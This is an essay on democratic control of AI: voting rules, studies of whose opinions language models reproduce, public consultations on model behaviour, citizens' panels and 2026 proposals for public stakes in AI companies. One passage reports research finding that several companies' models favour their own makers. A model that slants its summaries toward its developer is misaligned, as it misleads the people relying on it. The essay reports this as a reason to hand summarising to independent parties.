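Deliberation may remove a cycle before anyone votes. Suppose discussion persuades the third group that a warning is closer to a straight answer than a refusal is, so that it now ranks refusing last. A warning then beats both other rules by two to one. The groups still have different favourites, but they now place the rules on the same scale, from answering to refusing. Agreeing on a scale is a modest aim, and real deliberations provide some evidence on whether people can reach it. It is harder when a question involves several issues at once, such as drug deaths, privacy and distrust of the company, because people may have no single scale to agree on.

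Proportional rules divide decisions among groups instead of giving them all to the majority. If the same 60 to 40 split appeared on ten separate topics, the larger group could decide six and the smaller group four. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. Its method can be adjusted between proportional and majority results, but it fully respects majority rankings only at the extreme setting, so a developer has to choose a balance between them.

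It is less obvious what a proportional chatbot should do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish covering the range of views people hold, following a view the user specifies, and giving each view as often as the population holds it. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between three positions on whether a city should have more car-free streets, a chatbot that matched those shares would give each user one position roughly at random, when most users would learn more from hearing all three. Matching shares can also hide serious errors. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group favour a policy, a model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall split exactly. Proportionality is the wrong approach to dangerous requests, because an assistant should not help build weapons one time in ten even if 10 per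 cent of people thought it should help.

*Protecting minorities* with fixed limits deals with that case better. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a single average score lets a very helpful answer make up for a serious violation, and they want some requirements that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on ratings that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. A standard scoring model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another model estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end, which cut the figure to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary requests only from 68 to 66 per cent.

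But protection can't extend to everything a minority dislikes. If each of the three groups could veto its last choice on the drug question, the vetoes would eliminate all three rules. Protection has to cover serious harms and basic rights, and courts or legislatures have to decide which harms and rights qualify.

Letting users choose avoids many of these problems, because the group no longer needs one answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example in which half of the users get a benefit of 1 from one answer and nothing from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any single policy gives an average benefit of ½, but a system that gives each half its preferred answer gives everyone 1. The paper's method tailors answers to groups, even when they overlap, while keeping every group's answers within the same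 distance of a reference model.

They tested it by simulating comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best possible fixed mix of coffees was worth 1.28 times the mix that Nash learning produced for everyone. The ratio fell to 1.08 when Nash learning produced a different mix for each group, and it was 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally often, without any learning. So learning from everybody's preferences and then treating everyone alike was worse for some groups than ignoring preferences. The researchers chose the groups partly using a sample of the ratings. Coffee is also an easy case because what one person drinks doesn't harm anyone else.

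Their system sorts people by characteristics such as age and gender rather than letting them choose. A company that guesses a user's politics from her age may guess wrong, so it would be better to offer settings that she can see and change. Wu and Bodhwani add that pleasing each user does not show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. That hardly matters for an assistant's tone or its treatment of religion. It matters more for politics, because people whose chatbots all agree with them still have to govern a country together.

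The public still needs a single answer on the shared limits, which cover the matters where separate choices are most dangerous. A yes-or-no vote on one proposed limit cannot produce a cycle, but it gives much of the power to whoever drafts the proposal. The public controls the limits only if it also decides which proposals reach a vote and adopts its counting rule before anyone knows whom the rule will favour.

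## What AI systems reflect now, and what happened when the public was asked

AI models already answer questions that no public has voted on, and their answers resemble some people's opinions more than others'. In 2023, researchers began measuring whose opinions the answers resemble. Since then, companies and non-profits have run several trials in which members of the public said how AI systems should behave.

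### Whose opinions models reproduce

The simplest method is to give a model the multiple-choice questions that pollsters have already put to people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and 1,498 questions from surveys of Americans. They scored how well a model matched a group of people by averaging

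1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

over all the questions. *N* is the number of possible answers, and *W* is how far along the scale the group's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in the group picks the first and the model always picks the second, *W* is 1 and the score is about 0.67. If the model always picks the last, the score is 0.

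On most topics, the models were about as far from the general public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Training on human ratings seemed to make the match worse, although it is meant to bring models closer to people. Davinci, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. A later model with it, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, and conservatives least, scoring 0.661 and 0.711. It also tended to give a group's most common view as if everyone held it, so that Joe Biden's approval rating came out above 99 per cent.

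In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared an Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 questions from international surveys with the answers people had given. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent, although 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians had chosen it. When the questions were translated into Russian, the model's answers were still no closer to Russians' answers than to Americans'. When told to answer as a Russian would, the model produced something like a caricature, calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 per cent of the time, when only about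 31 per cent of Russians had said so.

Companies have since replaced those models, but later ones showed a similar pattern. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as one for travel advice. Some answers emphasised religion and tradition, and others reason and social change. A second set contrasted economic and physical security with personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models leaned towards reason and autonomy, and their answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards tradition and security.

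This uniformity also makes it harder to find out what people want. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If a company shows its raters four secular answers, their ratings can't reveal that anyone wanted a religious one. On average, the models produced at least one traditional answer in only 15 per cent of sets of four. When the researchers told the models to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. The models could write such answers, but the usual way of collecting ratings seldom showed them to raters.

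### What people ask for

The public might not want a model that matches its opinions exactly. Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat a close match as a target, and few people seem to ask for one. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, includes short statements by 1,500 English-speaking online workers on the principles an AI model should always follow. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these statements by the values they mention. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of them, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. Eighteen per cent of respondents objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Nobody mentioned democracy, but respondents were not asked who should decide how AI behaves.

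People who agreed on truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. Other requests conflicted directly. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57 per cent wanted it to seem human and 33 per cent did not. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent opposed them.

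These were quick answers to one question in a long survey, so they show what came to mind first. The sample also included few people from poorer countries, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately about which values they contained. Still, a small check of the same participants' conversations suggests that ratings alone can miss what people care about. Of the 50 conversations checked, 12 contained factual claims by a model, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. People who want the truth can't always recognise it, so a company that trains on their choices may make its model less truthful. This is a good reason to ask people for principles as well as ratings.

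### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans for principles and trained a model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

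The participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. Starting from 21 examples from the organisers, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but many AI agents can now send emails, so the public's view on whether agents should report their users would matter a great deal.

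Software then divided the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B).

The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest score among these statements was 0.723. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group supported would have scored 0.70 and been left out, even though about nine in ten participants overall supported it.

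*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic training but cautions that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair, because multiplying the two groups' levels of support let the smaller group block what the larger one wanted. But this protected only the two groups the software found. If a religious minority made up 3 per cent of each group and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94.

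Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the company and one from the public. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, age and race. Raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly preferred the company's on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the company's model declined to answer and the public's model explained why it was not faked.

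On the questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, the model with the public's constitution matched Americans' opinions less well than the other model, by two or three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions of its own, in keeping with the public's principles on impartiality. If they are right, a developer could follow the public's wishes and score worse on matching the public's opinions as a result.

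The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its new constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants never had to choose between free speech and preventing harm, for example, although a constitution matters most in such choices.

Anthropic had not committed to using the result. For Claude 3, released in 2024, it adopted one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities. The rest of the public's constitution remained a research experiment.

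### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort to compare the public's views with a company's existing rules, in this case OpenAI's Model Spec. The company had already run pilots with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For the new study, it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose the requests and used AI to write the answers, three of which it designed to cover different opinions.

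A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec, so the overall figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems.

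Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. The researchers noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which amendments to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, and put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

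OpenAI had a good reason for refusing tailored political content. The danger comes from sending millions of persuasive messages, each written for its recipient, but participants judged one answer at a time, and a single message looks harmless. The exercise can be criticized for not explaining this risk to them. OpenAI could have done so and asked again, and some participants might have changed their minds. It did not check even its final proposals with them. The public's answers were only advisory, and OpenAI did not follow them on the most contentious points.

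In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same participants' written criteria to find out why they preferred some answers. They published a full collection of about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and a distilled version with up to four compatible criteria per request. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75 per cent of comparisons.

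Hitzig and colleagues point out that the distilled version often favours the participants' dominant views. For example, one request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full collection of criteria included one for adding relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither is among the final four, which do require the answer to mention gender equality. That may well be a good rule, but a developer who saw only the final four would not know that anyone had wanted something else.

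### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

Meta's community forums gave people more opportunity to learn before they answered. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. The organisers recruited samples meant to represent each country. Participants filled in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, questioned experts and then filled in the questionnaire again. In each country, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers and could seem human, as long as users knew.

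Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them. The forum produced survey results and no trained model, so any effect on the company's products is hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues at Meta have since published 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by people in five countries. Any developer can use these comparisons for training, but none has to.

The Collective Intelligence Project has run its Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. Respondents have said they trust AI chatbots more than they trust the companies that make them. The project has used some of the results to write tests for existing models. Outsiders can use these tests, without the developer's permission, to check whether a model behaves as people said they wanted. Companies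 don't have to act on the test results, though the results can embarrass them.

Several of these exercises found a lot of agreement. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average participant group was far from evenly split on most statements. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, an online consultation on AI by a Taiwanese civic group, found that at least 70 per cent of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements about global priorities. But the level of agreement depends heavily on the statements and the participants. Taiwanese participants reached the same level of agreement on 43 of 75 statements about conflicts between human rights and local culture. A group of young people reached it on only two of 51 statements. Almost everyone can support a statement such as "AI should be fair", so a long list of agreed principles may not address the real disputes.

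People who agree on a word, like people who agree on a principle, may still want different things. In the Global AI Dialogues, a separate research project with a similar name, people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the Nigerian participants took this to mean good answers, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalised ones.

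### The Habermas Machine and AI summaries

AI can also help people deliberate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In small groups, people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each group, a language model drafted several statements that all the members might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

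More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and members' opinions tended to move closer together. The human mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals, so the study doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator. The researchers got similar results from an online citizens' assembly demographically representative of the United Kingdom. The questions were about British policy, and the answers didn't bind the government or DeepMind, or change the rules for any of Google's chatbots.

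Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that tools like this could end the choice between "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members because they need facilitators, venues and payments. AI can translate, moderate discussions and summarise thousands of comments at little extra cost per person. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland want people to keep making the decisions, and warn that chatbots may flatter participants instead of challenging them.

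Their most serious warning is that minority views are often under-represented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries that models write. If 200 of 10,000 comments come from deaf people who want better captions, a summary of the ten most common themes will probably leave them out. The evidence from the Habermas Machine is more encouraging, since its revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms. But each person in its small groups could read the draft and object to it, while people who comment on a national consultation usually can't, and few would notice that the summary had left them out.

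Fairly simple safeguards include publishing all the comments, letting contributors challenge the summary and reporting the views of important minorities separately. Someone other than the company should also run the summarising model. Finke and Casper found that several companies' models show some favouritism towards their makers, so it would be unwise to let one of them summarise the public's complaints about its own developer.

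### The people recruited and the people affected

The trials reached different publics, and each left out many people whom the technology affects.

| Trial | Who could take part | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | American adults who had already heard of generative AI | Users in other countries, and Americans new to the technology |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | People in 19 countries who could read English | Most of the world's population, who cannot read English |
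| Meta's 2023 forum | Residents of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Users in every other country, including India |
| Global Dialogues | People in dozens of countries who could take part online | People without internet access, whom AI can still affect |
| Habermas Machine | Residents of the United Kingdom | Few of those affected, since the questions were about British policy |

About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. OpenAI's stated aim is to benefit all of humanity, and that share would make sense only if the study were meant to represent American law or the company's paying customers. A sample that matched the world's population would be difficult to recruit and would still raise all the questions about who belongs to the public, but OpenAI could at least defend it as an answer to them.

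None of these trials selected people because an AI system had made a decision about them, and better sampling by country would not fix that. A job applicant rejected by software, or a claimant who lost benefits, could take part only by chance. If 2 per cent of a population has had that experience, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 such people. An estimate of their views would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, and their answers would barely change the overall average. Wu and Bodhwani note that dividing a sample into finer groups leaves fewer respondents in each, which makes claims about those groups less certain. To learn what rejected applicants want, an organiser has to deliberately recruit enough of them.

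The questions were also narrow, and most of those about AI concerned how a chatbot should talk. Participants did not decide whether a company should release a model, sell it to an army, put advertising in it or replace workers with it. Kasy criticizes the objectives that owners choose because they are profitable. A constitution that requires a chatbot to be friendly and objective does not affect the owner's decision to keep people using it for longer.

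### Panels chosen by lot

Kasy would give some of these decisions to panels of people chosen by lot, a method called sortition. Its main attraction is that everybody has the same chance of serving, whatever their wealth or connections. Unlike most voters, panel members also have good reason to study the subject, because each has a real share of the decision. The company trials are only indirect evidence for such panels, because most recruited from people who had signed up for surveys or online work, and many participants gave their views without discussing them with anyone.

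A lottery represents large groups well and small ones unreliably. A random panel of 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. For a group that makes up 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but they must then decide which groups deserve them.

Many people also decline invitations to take part. The organisers of Britain's 2020 citizens' assembly on climate change invited 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people agreed to join. The organisers drew the final 110 from those volunteers to match the population in age, education and concern about the climate, among other things. This corrects for the differences that organisers measure, but people who volunteer for several weekends of discussion may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Pay and childcare help more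 people take part.

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel stops resembling the public once it has learned about its subject. Everyone else then has to defer to people they did not choose and may disagree with. This is a strong objection to letting a panel make final decisions by itself, but it is much weaker if the panel makes a proposal that the rest of the public can debate and vote on. Ireland did this with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban in 2017, and about 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018.

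France's attempt went less well. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate change would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. Macron's public promise did not bind him, and an AI company's promise would probably be no stronger.

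All the company trials stayed at the advisory level of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, so they can't show how a panel would behave if its decisions were binding. Power might make members more careful. It would also give companies a reason to lobby them, and a panel of 100 people is much easier to lobby than an electorate. Short terms, public records of meetings, and independent experts whom the company did not choose would reduce that risk.

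A panel for the whole world would be even harder to create. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) describes a proposal for a standing body chosen by lottery from the world's population, building on a first global assembly held alongside the 2021 climate summit. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out several ways to use such assemblies to involve people affected by AI in decisions. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would include about four Americans, though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The panel might represent humanity better than any company's survey does, but the US government would not be obliged to listen to it.

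National panels have better prospects, because a legislature can give them legal powers. For example, a statute could require a developer to submit its model's main training objectives to a panel each year, publish the information the panel asked for and either accept its recommendations or defend a refusal before a regulator. The regulator would still make the final decision, and voters can influence the regulator through their representatives. Unlike in the trials so far, the company could not choose the panel's questions, select its members or stop it from meeting again.

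## Public ownership of AI

A citizens' panel, even one with legal powers, would be instructing a company that other people own. In 2026 a US senator, the US president and OpenAI each suggested that the public should own part of the AI companies instead.

An ordinary share carries a right to part of the profits and a right to vote on who runs the company. A government can hold either right without the other. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, so taxpayers will profit if the company does well. But the government accepted no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

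These rights address different complaints about AI. A share of the profits would help if AI makes a few owners very rich and leaves other people without work. Kasy objects that owners choose AI's objectives, and only a right to decide can change that. Governments can also raise money by taxing companies and influence them through regulation, without owning anything. Supporters of public ownership therefore need to show what it can achieve that taxes and regulation can't.

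### Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) helped to develop the standard economic answer to the question of public ownership. They start from the fact that contracts leave things out. Whoever owns a prison or a hospital decides everything that the contract doesn't mention. If a contract could describe everything the public wanted, it wouldn't matter who the owner was. They treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the same argument applies to it.

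In their model, a government wants a service and one manager runs it. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, *B*, and the running cost, *C*, are then

*B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

*C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*).

Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*). Improvements add *β*(*i*), net of their running costs. The government and the manager can both see these effects, but neither could prove them to a court, so no contract can cover them.

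A private manager owns the service and can cut costs without asking anyone. To be paid for an improvement, the manager has to negotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change. The government can also replace a public manager and still use the manager's idea, losing only a fraction *λ* of its value. The table shows how much of each dollar of gain or loss affects the manager's choice.

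| | Costs saved | Quality lost by cutting costs | Quality gained by improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would be best for society | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private owner | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Public manager | *λ*/2 | *λ*/2 | *λ*/2 |

A private owner cuts costs too far because the owner gives no weight to lost quality. A public manager does consider lost quality, but has weak reasons to save money or improve anything.

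Suppose a contractor runs a benefits office and could replace its human reviewers with software. Working out how to do this would take effort worth $5 million. The software would save $10 million a year, but wrong decisions that don't breach the contract would cost claimants $8 million. The contractor would gain $5 million and go ahead, although society would lose $3 million. A public manager would get at most half of the $2 million left after subtracting the claimants' losses from the savings, which is less than the $5 million of effort required.

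Now suppose another idea would improve decisions by $12 million and take $5 million of effort. The contractor can negotiate a payment of $6 million, so it does the work and society gains $7 million. A public manager with a *λ* of one half would get only $3 million and wouldn't pursue it. Across both ideas, society is $4 million better off with the contractor. If the second idea were worth only $8 million, the contractor wouldn't pursue it either, and society would be $3 million better off with the public office.

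Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership is better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, as in rubbish collection. They also favour it for making weapons, because innovation is very valuable and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They favour public control of foreign policy, the police and the armed forces, and make a reasonable case for public prisons. Schools and hospitals are harder to decide, because both innovation and hidden damage to quality matter a great deal. Competition helps if people can judge quality and leave, which Hart and colleagues think is more realistic for schools than for hospitals.

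The model initially assumes that the government wants what is best for society. Without that assumption, corruption makes politicians too willing to privatise, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe than a public employee would for a job. Patronage makes them too reluctant to privatise, because they can reward supporters with public jobs.

### What the model predicts for AI

Chatbots that people choose for themselves are good candidates for private ownership, at least as far as users can judge their quality. Software that decides benefit claims is a better candidate for public ownership, because claimants can't switch to another provider and a contract with a private supplier can't specify every way they might be treated badly.

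Innovation matters enormously in developing the most capable AI models, as it does in weapons production, but more of what the public wants is hard to write down. A law can require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it can't easily specify how hard the staff should look for them. A private owner has the strongest reason both to improve the AI model and to save money on the search. In such cases, the economic model of ownership doesn't show clearly whether public or private ownership is better.

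One argument for public ownership concerns extreme danger. Hart and colleagues imagine a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons under contract. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, but it would have to wait for the company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. If an AI system could do comparable harm, the government would have the same reason to own it, so that it could act early. But this argument depends on the government being trustworthy, because a ruler could use the same power to turn obedient AI against the public.

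Non-voting shares change none of this, so the model gives no reason to expect a fund that only collects dividends to make AI safer or better.

### Evidence from ambulances, hospitals and care homes

Stockholm's ambulance service is an unusually direct test of the model because dispatchers normally send the nearest ambulance, whoever owns it, and patients can't choose. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compared patients who called from the same small area between 2009 and 2016. Private ambulances arrived 7 per cent faster than public ones. The county monitored travel times and could fine firms whose crews were slow to set out.

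The contracts did not mention deaths. Patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 per cent more likely to die within three years, an increase of 0.42 percentage points on a risk of 31 per cent. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this amounted to about 420 more deaths for each year of the contracts. Private crews left 32 per cent more patients at home. Their employers used more overtime and temporary staff and gave less training. The estimated loss of healthy life was worth considerably more than the county saved.

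Older American veterans can often use either public veterans' hospitals or private ones. David Chan, David Card and Lowell Taylor compared veterans from the same postal areas who rode with ambulance companies that favoured different hospitals. According to NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost* (2022), treatment in a public hospital reduced deaths within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46 per cent, and reduced spending by 21 per cent. The lower spending doesn't fit the 1997 model, in which private provision always costs less. This is probably because the model assumes a fixed price, whereas the private hospitals received a fee for each service and so had little incentive to economise.

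In Swedish elderly care, by contrast, opening the sector to private firms lowered death rates, according to Bergman and colleagues (2016), as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice may explain why their own result differs, since nobody chooses an ambulance. Comparisons of ordinary state and private businesses are also mixed. Many find that private firms are more productive, others find no significant difference, and some find that companies still under state control do better. Sanchez-Navarro found in *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets* that state businesses were better at preserving jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but a company that keeps more staff isn't necessarily serving its customers better.

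How the owner gets paid and whether users can leave therefore seem to matter about as much as who the owner is. An AI system that ranks benefit claims is more like an ambulance than a care home that a family picked, because claimants can't choose a different one. However, none of this evidence concerns invention, so it can't show whether a publicly owned laboratory would have developed models as good as those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

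### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax that companies would pay in their own stock. He introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public received half of the AI business only. The fund could not sell the shares or bail the companies out.

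President Trump said in June that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes that would make the American public "essentially" a partner. He had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for taking stakes in AI companies. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. By July, Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

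| Proposal | Right to profits | Right to decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of the stock of large AI companies | A public commission would vote the shares. | In Congress since June 2026 |
| Trump's stakes | "Pieces" of unstated size | Not specified | Under discussion in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen | None described | A company's policy suggestion |
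| Altman's 5 per cent | A twentieth of each leading company | Too small to control a company | Reported in July 2026 |

Someone who tells a pollster that the public should have a stake in AI could mean any of these. The answer is therefore hard to interpret unless the pollster specifies the stake's size and whether it includes voting rights.

Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it even if both houses approved it. Opponents would also challenge it in court, where they could argue that it takes property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

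The companies' own suggestions mostly concern money. Amodei has written about funding a basic income by taxing relevant companies or capital gains, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and let the public "stand up and say no".

### The payments and the votes

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. If the fund held 5 per cent stakes in the same companies, the annual payment would be about $100 per person.

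The source of the money is much less clear. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects it to rely on dividends, and he concedes that many AI companies make no profit yet. The owners of the other half of the shares would receive dividends too, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Until AI companies' profits grow enormously, Congress would have to accept much smaller payments or find the money elsewhere.

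The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they fell in value. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But whoever owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, and families who had come to rely on the payments would feel the loss.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders says the commission could block decisions that hurt Americans, such as those that would destroy many jobs.

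Half of the votes could block a shareholders' resolution but not pass one. Shareholders also make few decisions directly, such as electing directors and approving mergers. Directors and managers decide whether to release a model and what to train it to do, so Sanders also asked in his article for equal representation on each company's board. Half of the stock may not carry half of the votes unless the law requires it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of the shares but controls about 61 per cent of the votes, and some AI companies let a trust or non-profit choose directors.

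Public votes could still help with Kasy's problem. In the earlier example, design A earned a firm 10 and harmed outsiders, while design B earned it 7, so the firm preferred A. A commission with half the shares would lose 1.5 by choosing B, and the rest of the public would gain 5. Its members would choose B if they cared about the public as a whole, but would choose A, like any other investor, if they saw their job as maximising the fund's value.

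### Humanity's knowledge and America's fund

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the wealth they produce must therefore benefit humanity. The fund in his bill, however, would belong to Americans. Novelists in Lagos and programmers in Warsaw, who also wrote text that the companies used, would get nothing. If the fund paid the same $350 billion equally to everyone on earth, each person would receive about $43 a year, which would be a significant sum for the poorest people.

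Sanders compares the fund with the ones Norway and Alaska built with oil revenue. Norway's oil lay under its part of the sea, so it was fairly clear who owned it, but nobody has divided human knowledge between countries. Sanders could reply that Congress can tax American companies but can't set up a world government, and that other countries are free to tax AI too. That is a good practical reason to start with an American fund, but it doesn't explain why Americans should keep all the money.

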